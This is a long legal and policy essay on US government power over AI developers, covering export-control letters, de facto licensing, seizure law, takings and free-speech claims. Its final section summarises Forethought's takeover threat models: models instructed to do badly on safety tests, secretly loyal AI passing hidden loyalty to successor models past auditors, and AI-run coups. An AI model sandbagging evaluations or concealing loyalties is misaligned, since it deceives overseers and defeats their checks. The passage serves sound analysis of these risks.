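2. **Choose a control.** Commerce then controls exports of those technologies. It can publish a regulation, or it can impose an interim control, for example "by informing a person that a license is required for export", in the wording that FindLaw reproduces.
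3. **Send the letter.** Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. It takes effect at once, and Commerce does not have to publish it or ask for comments.
4. **Enforce it.** The company must get a license before exporting, or face civil and criminal penalties. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* notes that the requirement lasted until Commerce sent another letter.

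Commerce had often sent such letters to chip companies to stop particular sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the letter to Anthropic unprecedented, because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

That breadth is a legal problem for Commerce. Besides the statute, the letter cited a Bureau of Industry and Security regulation that allows individual notices when an item might end up in military-intelligence use in certain countries, which include China, Russia and Venezuela but not Canada or Britain. Commerce could reply that the regulation also covers "diversion", and that someone in Toronto could pass results to Chinese intelligence.

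S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. Other departments may have no right to approve each letter, but the statute allows interim controls only on technologies that the interagency process has first identified. In court, Commerce might therefore have had to show that this process had covered models like Mythos.

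### Whether using a model is an export

The most important legal question is whether a foreigner who types a question into a model and gets an answer has received an export. The rules plainly cover sending controlled technology abroad. They also treat a company's revealing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's own country, which lawyers call a deemed export.

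Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* and Rozenshtein both find the case much stronger for a model's weights than for its use. The table applies their reasoning to hypothetical users.

| User | Did the directive apply? | How strong is the case that this is an export? |
|---|---|---|
| A US citizen or permanent resident in Chicago | No | There is no export. |
| A French engineer, in San Francisco on a visa, who works on the weights at Anthropic | Yes | Strong. The engineer has access to the technology itself. |
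| An Indian student, in Boston on a visa, who asks Fable 5 questions | Yes | Weak. The student sees only answers. |
| A Canadian lawyer in Toronto who asks Fable 5 questions | Yes | Weak. The weights stay on the servers that run the model. |
| A US citizen visiting Paris who asks Fable 5 questions | Perhaps, if remote use counts as sending the model abroad | Weak, for the same reason. |

Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. They are the people the government might most want to exempt.

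Commerce's past positions support the other side. It has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and in 2016 it said that merely potential access to a technology is not a release. The rule on deemed exports also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Commerce could argue that models are different because of distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of this. Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that some answers might themselves count as controlled technology, for example if they contain the information needed to build a cyber weapon. That would justify restricting dangerous answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters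 could not reliably block those answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not clearly cover such access. Still, the 2018 act gave Commerce one advantage over IEEPA, which exempts "informational materials".

### Why no court ruled on the directive

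Companies usually challenge a federal agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside arbitrary decisions. The U.S. Code exempts most export-control decisions from that act's rules on public comment and judicial review. A company could still argue that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution, but such claims are generally harder to win.

Anthropic chose to negotiate. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23 and asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the directive, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion's staff in Canada had lost access to the models. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion.

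The directive lasted 18 days, very little time for a lawsuit. Commerce could impose another and lift it before a judge decided whether the first was lawful. After its wartime seizure of Montgomery Ward, the government similarly returned the property before the Supreme Court could rule.

### OpenAI's release and the partner lists

On June 26, the day Anthropic got permission for the partial release of Mythos 5, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of opening it to everyone as planned. OpenAI said it was limiting access at the government's request and had told officials who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". Ruwitch and Simon (2026) reported in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* that OpenAI had also agreed to let the administration screen the model's users.

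On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats this as evidence that the government now approves releases. OpenAI received no known order, only a request to delay the launch, but the request came two weeks after officials had shut down a competitor's best models.

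Later in July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse where companies and agencies share information about software flaws that AI has found. Executive Order 14409 had called for the clearinghouse but gave it no role in choosing customers. CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that Gold Eagle would also let the White House decide which companies could use new models early. Anthropic had previously chosen the members of its Glasswing program for Mythos, and OpenAI had chosen the members of a similar program, Daybreak. Under the reported arrangement, both companies would need the government's approval for their lists.

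A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that participation is voluntary. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* sided with CNBC's sources, citing the shutdown of Anthropic's models and OpenAI's limited release. The official's denial and the report could both be literally true, because approving a list of early customers is different from approving a release. But if a developer plans to release a model only to selected customers, approving the list is the same as approving the release.

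Shortly before the CNBC report, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which at least matched Fable and GPT-5.6 on one independent benchmark. Sacks, who had defended the June directive, wrote that other countries would not follow American rules and that the United States could lose the AI race by slowing itself down.

### A framework that only some developers have seen

In August an official said the administration had finished the voluntary framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House did not publish it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the big companies had been able to read it, while officials had largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked for the framework to be published.

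Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Publishing the NSA's cyber tests would help developers train models to pass them, and might show attackers which abilities worry the government most. The reason for keeping the basic procedure secret is less clear. On October 13 the framework was still unpublished, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) listed basic facts that remained unknown, including which models the framework covers and whether a participating company can share its model with foreign governments.

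A small developer may therefore not know whether its next model is covered or how long a review might delay the launch, while OpenAI and Anthropic can call the officials involved.

### Warnings and a new chip rule in the fall

In an October interview, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, said he would use a range of executive tools, including export controls, against AI companies that did not cooperate with the government (The Information, *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*). The Commerce Department runs export controls, not the Pentagon, but Michael was a member of Trump's task force on "super intelligence".

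DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, wrote on October 26 that a task force under Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, was still shaping the government's relationship with developers. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted developers to tell the government how they use AI to build new models.

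On November 15 Commerce issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips, to keep Chinese companies, for example, from avoiding limits on buying chips by renting them in another country. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule restricts sales to outside data centers in countries under arms embargoes and requires licenses for five more countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), concerns chips and servers, not finished models. Commerce published this rule, whereas the June directive to Anthropic became public only because Bloomberg obtained the letter.

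### A public ownership stake

Trump has also shown interest in the government owning stakes in AI companies, such as the 5 percent that OpenAI reportedly discussed giving it. The main benefit of a stake that size would be financial because, unlike Commerce's letter, it would not let officials stop a launch.

Owning shares in AI developers could also distort the government's decisions about releases. Suppose the government owned 5 percent of OpenAI and none of Anthropic. Each time officials delayed an Anthropic model, some customers would probably switch to OpenAI, and the government's shares would gain value. Equal stakes in every leading developer would remove the incentive to favor one of them, but the government would still profit from keeping new competitors out.

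### How voluntary is the system?

The government has a reasonable formal argument that taking part is voluntary. Executive Order 14409 requires nothing of developers and disclaims any licensing power. The June directive did not punish Anthropic for avoiding the review, because agencies had not yet designed the framework and Anthropic had let the government test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its release. The government says it acted because Anthropic refused a specific request after the launch. One lobbyist told Axios that the episode might be a one-off (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*).

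But cooperating before a launch did not protect Anthropic, and officials have since tied export controls to participation in the executive order's process. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know Commerce has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread if its developer ignores that process. Michael gave a broader warning in October. A developer that stays out now has to consider that it may lose its foreign customers at short notice.

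The Center for American Progress calls the result de facto licensing. The term fairly describes the pressure on leading developers, although a company can still legally release a model without approval unless it has received a directive. A formal license would be better for developers in one respect, because the law would normally set out the requirements for getting one.

Using this threat also has drawbacks for the government. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, told Axios that the shutdown undermined its program to export American AI. Foreign customers may hesitate to build on a model that Washington can withdraw overnight. A future shutdown may disrupt Americans less. HSF Kramer noticed that while the directive was in force, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. If developers learn to separate American users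 from foreign ones, Commerce could cut off foreign users without cutting off Americans.

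## The legal limits on seizing an AI company today

No president has tried to take possession of an AI developer, so no court has ruled on whether one can. If a president did, the developer's lawyers would probably challenge the president's authority first, because a judge who finds the seizure unauthorized can order the government to return the property, as happened after Truman seized the steel mills in 1952. The other limits are weaker because the government could still keep the data centers, though it might have to pay for what it took, lose a free speech claim, or lose the engineers.

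### Authority in three situations

Seizing an AI developer could fall into any of the three categories in Justice Robert Jackson's *Youngstown* opinion, depending on what Congress has done about the subject.

A president has the strongest legal basis for seizing a company when a statute authorizes it. Suppose the country is at war, a developer refuses a military order, and officials take its data center under the industrial mobilization law. The developer would face a heavy burden in challenging the seizure, and its best arguments would be about the law's wording, such as whether a data center is a plant or whether computing time is a product. If a court accepted one of those arguments, no statute would authorize the seizure, and the government would be in roughly the same legal position as Truman when he seized the steel mills in 1952.

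A president would probably have the best case for a seizure without a statute if, in peacetime, a model started breaking into power companies' networks, its developer could not stop it, and the president took over the data centers for ten days. No law mentions such an event, so the government could argue that Congress has been silent, and that some of the justices in *Youngstown* left room for a short seizure or a response to a threatened attack. The developer would reply that Congress has passed several laws on when the government may take plants, and that it let the DPA's requisition power lapse and later repealed it. Truman lost to a similar argument. But those laws are about obtaining supplies rather than stopping a dangerous machine, so a court might find that Congress had never considered the question.

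A president who ignores a statute's terms is in the weakest legal position. Examples would be seizing a plant under the Selective Service Act without the 60-day wait for large orders, or using IEEPA to take ownership of an American developer in peacetime. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson pointed out in the 2026 tariff case that a 1941 law had let the president transfer foreign-owned property to an agency of the president's choice, and that Congress left this language out of IEEPA in 1977. The confiscation power Congress added in 2001 does not cover American owners, and a court would struggle to read a broader power into the law.

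Congress could provide the missing legal authority by passing a new law, though perhaps not one aimed at a single company. The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a named person without a trial. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) note in *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* that Anthropic raised this objection to Trump's order against the company in its lawsuit. The ban is among the Constitution's limits on Congress, so the objection is rather weak against a presidential order. It would be stronger if Congress took over a named developer as a punishment.

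### What the tariff ruling changed

The U.S. Supreme Court most recently addressed the major questions doctrine, under which courts hesitate to find vast powers in vague statutes, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from all trading partners. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent at one point. The government collected more than $200 billion while the tariffs were in effect, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

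On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The government had relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are 16 words apart in the statute. The majority found that Congress treats regulating and taxing as separate powers, and that when Congress lets a president impose tariffs, it says so and sets limits. The six justices disagreed on whether they needed the major questions doctrine to reach that result.

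| Justices | Does IEEPA allow tariffs? | View of the doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts | No | A president who claims an extraordinary power needs clear authorization, even under an emergency law. |
| Gorsuch | No | The doctrine protects Congress's powers, so broad or general words are not enough. |
| Barrett | No | The doctrine is part of reading a law in context, and less obvious clues can be enough. |
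| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | The Court did not need it, because an ordinary reading gives the same answer. |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | It should not apply to foreign affairs, and the authorization was clear anyway. |

In the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources*, the lawyer Max Sarinsky counts at least five justices who treat the doctrine as an aid to finding a law's best meaning rather than as a weight against the government. Sarinsky also counts at least five who would apply it, if at all, only to a power that is new, transforms the official's role, and has great economic and political significance.

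Sarinsky's three conditions give different results for different uses of the DPA. The Pentagon routinely uses priority orders, so an order giving it priority access to an existing model is not new, but an order to retrain a model would be new and possibly transformative. Rozenshtein accepts that Congress wrote the act to direct industry and clearly authorized some compulsion, but thinks a demand becomes harder to defend the further it gets from priority access to an existing product.

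Taking possession of a developer under the act's allocation power would be even harder. The government might argue that a president who can tell a data center what to run can also take the lesser step of sending someone to run it. In the tariff case, it similarly argued that because IEEPA lets the president compel or prohibit imports, it must also allow the milder step of taxing them. The Court answered that tariffs differ in kind from those powers. A developer could say the same about possession, and add that the act once had a separate requisition power, which suggests that the allocation power never included one.

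The ruling matters much less if a president uses a plant-seizure law, because those laws expressly allow the government to take possession. A dispute would be about whether the law covers data centers and models, and the doctrine might still influence the answer.

The government could also argue that the major questions doctrine doesn't apply. Gorsuch wrote that it may have less force where the president and Congress have overlapping powers, for example over the armed forces. Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, turns this into a test of whether the president would have any constitutional power to rely on without the statute. Del Terzo thinks the answer is no for export controls on civilian technology. It may be yes for technology with clear military uses. A leading AI model has both civilian and military uses, so each side could emphasize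 the uses that support its case. But *Youngstown* makes it difficult to rely on military powers for a seizure inside the country.

A president might have more power to seize an AI company in wartime. Kavanaugh's dissent cited *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), in which the Court read a general authorization to use force after the September 11 attacks as permission to detain enemy fighters, although the law never mentioned detention. A president fighting under a similar authorization could argue that it also permits seizing a data center. Gorsuch replied that detaining the enemy is a traditional part of war. Presidents have often taken over domestic factories in wartime, but nearly always under laws written for that purpose, which weakens the comparison with detention.

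Only three justices relied on the doctrine in the tariff case. A developer would need five votes, so its lawyers would also have to show that the government had misread the statute under the ordinary rules of statutory interpretation.

### Paying for a temporary takeover

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use, even if it leaves the old managers in charge. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that the government's possession of a mine for about five months in 1943 was a taking. Officials had required the mine's managers to act as government agents, fly the American flag and put up signs reading "United States Property".

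They could not agree on the price. The mine had lost $36,128.96 during those months. A lower court had awarded the company only $2,241.26, mostly for extra payments to workers that the War Labor Board had called for. Five justices upheld that award, for two different reasons:

- Justice Black and three others thought that a government that runs a business is entitled to its profits and must bear its losses. The company could not get the rest of its losses because it had not appealed.
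- Justice Stanley Reed thought the government owed only for losses that it had caused. Otherwise it would have to cover the losses of every failing railroad it took over in an emergency.

The four dissenters would have awarded the company nothing, because it had not shown that the seizure left it worse off than a strike would have.

The difference could be large for an AI developer that spends more than it earns. Suppose a developer is losing $1 billion a month when the government takes it over, and then loses $1.2 billion a month during six months of government control. The government would owe $7.2 billion under Black's approach, which covers all operating losses, but only $1.2 billion under Reed's, which covers the increase the government caused. The dissenters would want proof that the company would have avoided the extra $1.2 billion if left alone.

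Black added that the normal payment for a temporary taking is the reasonable value of using the property, which the coal company had not claimed. Reed doubted that anyone could calculate this for a whole working railroad held for an uncertain period. Calculating it for an AI developer would be at least as difficult, since the developer's main product may be out of date before the government returns the company.

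### Permanent ownership, and orders to stop

If the government keeps the property for good, it usually owes the owner the market value, which would make nationalizing a leading developer extremely expensive. Senator Sanders's plan for a 50 percent stake would avoid that cost by calling the transfer of shares a tax. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) calls this plain confiscation, partly because the plan is meant to give the government control as well as revenue, and compares it to taking half of someone's house. Sanders justifies the plan on the grounds that developers built their models from other people's work, often without permission or payment. The article replies that the remedy for misused work is a lawsuit by the people who made it, and that the plan would pay them nothing.

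It also acknowledges that a president who obtains shares through pressure or subsidies, as Trump did with Intel, is less obviously violating the Constitution. A company that signs an agreement has trouble proving later that the government took anything.

The government can also owe less for closing a business than for running it. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to shut down, and the owners sued for compensation. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 1958 because the government had not occupied or used the mines (FindLaw). An order to stop training a model might therefore cost a developer as much as a seizure but give it a weaker claim to compensation.

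### When the government copies the weights

If the government copied a model's weights, the developer would still have the originals. To claim compensation, the developer would have to show that it had lost some other property, most likely a trade secret, which is valuable information that its owner takes care to keep secret. Musser (2026) argues in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that trade-secret law can protect weights but copyright probably cannot, because copyright requires a human author and a mathematical process produces the weights.

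The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data that it had to submit to the Environmental Protection Agency to sell pesticides. It objected when Congress let the agency use the data to judge competitors' applications and disclose some of it to the public. The U.S. Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property under the Fifth Amendment, but that Monsanto's claim depended on what it could reasonably have expected when it submitted each piece of data.

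| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law then promised | Could it be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | Nothing specific about this data | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | Secrecy and exclusive use, if the company marked the data as a trade secret | Yes |
| After September 30, 1978 | Only limited protection, which the company knew about | No |

For an AI developer, how the government gets the weights may therefore matter as much as what it does with them. A company that hands over its weights for testing, knowing that officials may share them, would have a weak legal claim. Its claim would be much stronger if officials copied the weights during a seizure or broke a written promise of secrecy. The hard case is a law that forbids a company to release a model unless it submits the weights. The Court treated Monsanto's later submissions as a voluntary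 exchange for permission to sell, but Musser notes that some scholars think the government cannot legally make companies give up property rights to get a license.

Suppose a developer spent $2 billion training a model and still expects to earn $6 billion from it, after running costs, before it becomes obsolete. Of that, $5.5 billion would come from private customers and $0.5 billion from government agencies. Officials then copy the model's weights and let the company keep operating.

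| What the government does with its copy | What the developer loses | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the model for its own agencies and keeps the weights secret | Government sales | $0.5 billion |
| Also gives the weights to a contractor, which wins a fifth of the private business | Government sales and $1.1 billion from private customers | $1.6 billion |
| Publishes the weights, so that anyone can offer the model at cost | Nearly all expected earnings | Up to $6 billion |

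The $2 billion spent on training would not settle the price, because the model could be worth much more or much less than that. Reed wrote in the coal case that compensation depends on the owner's loss, not the government's gain, so the government might owe no more for a model it used to win a battle than for one it never used. The developer would also want compensation for damage to its later models if competitors learned its methods from the published weights, but that damage would be difficult to prove.

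O'Connor, who dissented in part in *Monsanto*, distinguished public disclosure from use inside the agency, and thought that disclosing even the oldest data would be a taking. Lower courts have had few chances to develop these distinctions. Musser found only one case in which a court struck down a whole statute for taking trade secrets. The statute was a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies reveal their ingredients, and the two judges in the majority disagreed about why it was invalid.

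Giving the weights to a contractor would probably still count as "public use". In *Monsanto* the Court found a public use even though competitors might benefit most directly, because Congress had wanted to avoid duplicate research and bring products to market faster.

The government might argue that it owes no compensation. Musser notes that the government can sometimes take property in an emergency without paying, and *TakeTok*, a comment in a University of Chicago law journal, describes two old exceptions to the duty to pay, for contraband and for national defense regulation. These arguments suit an order to shut down a dangerous model better than a decision to copy a model because it is useful.

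The remedy is the most important part of *Monsanto* for a developer that wants its secret back. The Court held that the trial judge should not have blocked the law, because a company can sue for compensation afterward. A developer that argues only about payment will probably receive money, perhaps years later, while the government keeps the weights.

### Retraining and free speech

If officials ordered a developer to retrain its model to help with tasks it now refuses, the developer could also argue that they were forcing it to speak. Deciding how a model answers moral or political questions resembles editing. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude on written principles. Lee and colleagues say that the values a company trains into a model are arguably expressive choices, and that removing them makes a fundamentally different system. On this view, an order to retrain Claude would make Anthropic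 write something it disagrees with.

The main precedent is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Texas and Florida laws restricting how social media companies moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts, but the majority reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it chooses and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. A developer could argue that it does more than this because it shapes every answer its model writes.

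Several justices were less certain about automated systems. Barrett asked whether a company still makes an expressive choice if it lets an AI model decide which posts are hateful. The people who train a model do not know what it will write, and few readers take a chatbot's answer for the company's opinion. *Moody* also concerns messages that the public sees. If a retrained model only sorted satellite images on a classified network, it would be hard to identify an audience or a message.

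Whether an order compels speech would depend on what it requires the company to do. Copying weights doesn't require anyone to say anything, and *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. An order to delete a contract term that bans surveillance looks more like regulating a sale than compelling speech. An order to write new training examples in which the model praises a policy would be much closer to compelled speech.

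Even if a court treated retraining as speech, the government could win by showing a strong enough need and no reasonable alternative. A war might create that need, but the government would have trouble showing it had no alternative if a competing lab were willing to sell it a similar model without the disputed limits.

### Can engineers be made to stay?

The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude, except as punishment for a crime. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the Supreme Court struck down a law that in effect made it a crime for a worker to leave a job after taking an advance on wages. A president who took over an AI developer could offer researchers more money or appeal to their patriotism, but could not jail them for resigning.

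The government has more power over people who stop work together. The Russell Sage Foundation's *The miners' case and the public interest* records that the government obtained an injunction when miners struck in 1946 while it held the soft-coal mines. The Supreme Court later upheld contempt findings against the union and its leader, treating the miners as government employees for this purpose. According to Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, Truman's plan would also have made the steelworkers federal employees. A court might therefore order AI researchers to call off an organized walkout at a seized lab. The Taft-Hartley Act similarly allows 80-day injunctions, but it provides that no individual has to work without consent.

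The military draft is an exception to the ban on involuntary servitude, so the government could in principle draft engineers and assign them to a data center. Congress would have to authorize a draft first, since the government has not been able to call people up since 1973.

### How fast a court could act

A temporary restraining order could come within days of a seizure, but final rulings take longer. The Supreme Court decided the steel case exceptionally fast, 55 days after Truman's order. In the tariff litigation, the companies sued in April 2025 (*Learning Resources v. Trump*), and the Supreme Court ruled about ten months later. Anthropic won its first order against the Pentagon less than three weeks after suing, but eight months later the appeal was still pending.

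Judges usually defer more to the president on facts than on the meaning of a law. In the tariff case, Roberts disclaimed any special competence in economics or foreign affairs, but the Court still decided what "regulate" means. In an AI case, a judge would probably hesitate to reject a president's finding that war was imminent or that a model was dangerous, but might readily decide that a model is not a "product".

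Congress can also reduce the courts' role. Del Terzo notes that when the president blocks a foreign takeover of an American company under the DPA, the law shields the decision and the finding of a security threat from judicial review. The wartime seizure laws contain no such provision. The two conflicting 2026 rulings on Anthropic show that judges can differ over how much deference the Pentagon deserves, even in the same dispute.

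Even a short delay before a court rules can be decisive when the government wants a model's weights. In 1952, the government could undo its seizure of the steel mills by returning them. If officials copied a model and a judge ruled against them days later, they could return the data center and delete their copy, but the developer would have no good way to check whether another copy existed. Anyone who used the model before the ruling could also have saved its answers and trained a second model on them. An order to delete the first model would not necessarily cover the second.

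The developer's lawyers would therefore want a court order before the government copied the weights, or at least one that kept the copy sealed while the case continued. *Monsanto* makes such an order hard to get if the only complaint is that the government has not paid. The developer would have a better chance if it argued that the president had no authority to take the weights and that no later judgment could make them secret again.

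## Safeguard against private power or path to executive power

A court can order a president to give back an AI developer that he had no authority to seize, but Congress can grant him that authority. The case for doing so depends on whether a developer that nobody can control is more dangerous than a president who controls one. The research organization Forethought has written the most detailed analyses of both dangers, and they offer some support for both granting and withholding that authority.

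### The case for emergency authority

If a developer automates its own research and its systems improve faster each month, ordinary regulation may not keep up. Biden's Commerce Department took more than ten months to propose a permanent rule on AI reporting, and never finished it. By the time a regulator had collected comments and defended a rule in court, the developer might have built several generations of models that the regulator did not foresee.

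Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes a scenario in which the head of a private company seizes power. The company's AI systems take over its research, then its other office work and finally its physical work, until it has no human employees. It raises trillions of dollars and builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive has the robots build an army of tiny drones, uses them against key military and government officials, and declares himself acting head of state.

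Officials might not see this coming. A lab can keep its best model for internal use, and Forethought noted that, as of April 2025, it did not have to publicly disclose what such a model could do. A chief executive might also instruct a model to do badly on safety tests. A government that can only ask questions would then get false answers, which is a reason to let officials enter the building and run the systems themselves.

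Another argument for emergency powers is democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, whereas the founder of an AI company answers at most to directors and shareholders. If someone has to decide whether a superhuman system keeps running, elected officials have a better claim to do it, because the decision affects many people who are neither customers nor investors.

The argument from speed mainly supports a power to stop a model, which does not require seizing anything. In June 2026, one letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two models within hours. Seizure helps only if the developer disobeys or cheats, and it works only while the developer is strong enough to ignore an order but too weak to keep soldiers out of its data centers. Nobody knows whether that stage would last years or days.

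The argument from democracy supports action by Congress more strongly than action by a president alone. The Supreme Court made Truman return the steel mills he had seized, even though he had won an election.

### How AI could help someone seize power

Forethought observes that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers to carry out their orders, and that these people sometimes refuse. There were more than 200 successful coups worldwide between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely have them, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Advanced AI could remove this protection in three ways.

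An institution might replace its staff with AI systems that openly obey its leader. A president could argue that a commander in chief is entitled to obedience, and the designers might never settle what a military robot should do when an order conflicts with the law. Crises make this kind of replacement more likely. Armies rush new weapons into service in wartime, and a head of state might use emergency powers during a pandemic or unrest to deploy AI across the government with little oversight.

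AI systems could also be secretly loyal to one person. A chief executive who had replaced the research staff with obedient AI could tell it to build this loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would pass it on to the models they designed. Eventually the army might buy robots that passed every security test and later carried out a coup. Outside auditors might miss the hidden loyalty if their own AI were weaker than the lab's, or if the lab kept them from examining the model's internals and training data.

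Finally, a few people might have far better AI than everyone else. Forethought estimated that by 2030 a company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system as efficient as the human brain. Someone with sole use of that workforce could hack an army's robots, or design and build weapons without human workers who might report it. Controlling part of the armed forces could be enough to seize power, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

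A president might be able to seize power without force. In another Forethought scenario, a head of state centralizes all leading AI development in a new agency and keeps the best systems for himself. He uses them to help win elections, watch the population and prosecute opponents selectively. He then carries out a cyberattack, blames a foreign power, invokes emergency powers and eventually dissolves the legislature.

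Taking over a lab would affect these dangers differently.

| Danger | Who is best placed to exploit it | What a government takeover of the lab might change |
|---|---|---|
| Openly loyal systems | A president or military commander, or a chief executive inside the company | The people who train the model now work for the government, so the president has less resistance to overcome. |
| Secretly loyal systems | Whoever runs the lab | The old chief executive loses the opportunity and the new manager gains it. |
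| Exclusive access | Chief executives and senior officials | Access passes from company leaders to officials, and fewer people have it if the government also merges rival labs. |

A government that keeps AI out of the hands of company founders could still lose control to the person it appoints to run its own project. In the scenario that combines all three dangers, the US government starts a central AI project in 2030 and appoints a scientist named Nathan Reeves to run it. Reeves replaces the researchers with AI and makes the military's systems secretly loyal to himself. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House.

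Forethought does not say how likely these scenarios are. In April 2025, it wrote that all three dangers required much more advanced AI than existed then. Openly or secretly loyal systems also become dangerous mainly when governments and armies rely heavily on them.

### Several companies or one project

Independent companies could refuse to help with a president's unlawful plans. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) explains what would disappear if the government merged them:

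- **Rivals.** The single project would have more resources than any one company has now. Outside it, fewer people would have both the expertise to notice wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. It would also no longer have to compete for customers by showing that its systems served them and not the developer.
- **Access.** Companies that compete for customers sell them better products sooner and at lower prices. Without that pressure, the public would probably get weaker AI, and the gap between the project and everybody else would grow.
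- **Distance from the government.** A president has only so much time and attention. Several companies would each get a little of it, but a single project could become closely tied to the White House.

A well-designed project could keep some of these benefits, for example by letting many companies adapt and sell its models. Forethought doubts that such arrangements would last, because they would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival".

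A simple calculation supports one part of this argument and weakens another. Suppose there are three independent labs, each with a 40 percent chance of refusing an unlawful request. The chance that at least one refuses, and can warn the public, is 1 - 0.6³, or about 78 percent. But the government needs only one lab to agree, and the chance that all three refuse is 0.4³, or about 6 percent. A single project equally willing to refuse would do so 40 percent of the time. Merging the labs would therefore make a public warning less likely but a complete refusal more likely, provided the managers stayed equally independent, which they probably would not if the president appointed them.

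Independent companies are better at warning the public than at stopping the government. That matches what happened in February 2026, when Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms started a national argument but other developers accepted them.

Forethought concluded that merging the labs is "probably net bad". It called this very uncertain, but warned against confidence that merging would be good. A single project might be easier to protect from spies. It would also end the race between Western companies, although China might respond by speeding up. Forethought thought that the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement mattered more than the number of projects. Its objections to merging apply only partly to a takeover of one developer, because the others would stay in business.

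### What emergency theorists hold

Scholars argued about emergency powers long before anyone applied the debate to AI. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the law professor Bruce Ackerman accepts that a government must act visibly after a terrorist attack, to prevent another and to reassure the public. But he fears a cycle in which each attack leads to harsher permanent laws. He would therefore give the executive strong powers for a short time and let them lapse unless the legislature renews them by increasingly large majorities.

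Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, also law professors, have more faith in the executive. They argue in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that it has the speed, secrecy and information an emergency requires, and that judges and legislators should usually defer to it. They doubt that officials balance liberty and security worse in a crisis than at other times, or that each crisis reliably leaves the government with more power. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010) they add that elections and public opinion restrain modern presidents, and that laws do so only weakly.

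The economic historian Robert Higgs argues in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that crises have a ratchet effect on the US government, which grows quickly in a crisis and shrinks afterward, but not to the size it would otherwise have been. Court rulings remain as precedents, interest groups defend the new programs, and the public gets used to them. For example, a lending agency from the First World War became the model for a larger one in 1932.

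The history of American seizures supports both views to some extent. Most owners got their property back, and Congress let the Defense Production Act's requisition power lapse. But Congress has kept renewing the act's less dramatic powers, and presidents have found new uses for them. Expanded legal powers seem to last longer than government control of companies. A seized AI developer could be an exception, because the government might return the company and keep a copy of its model.

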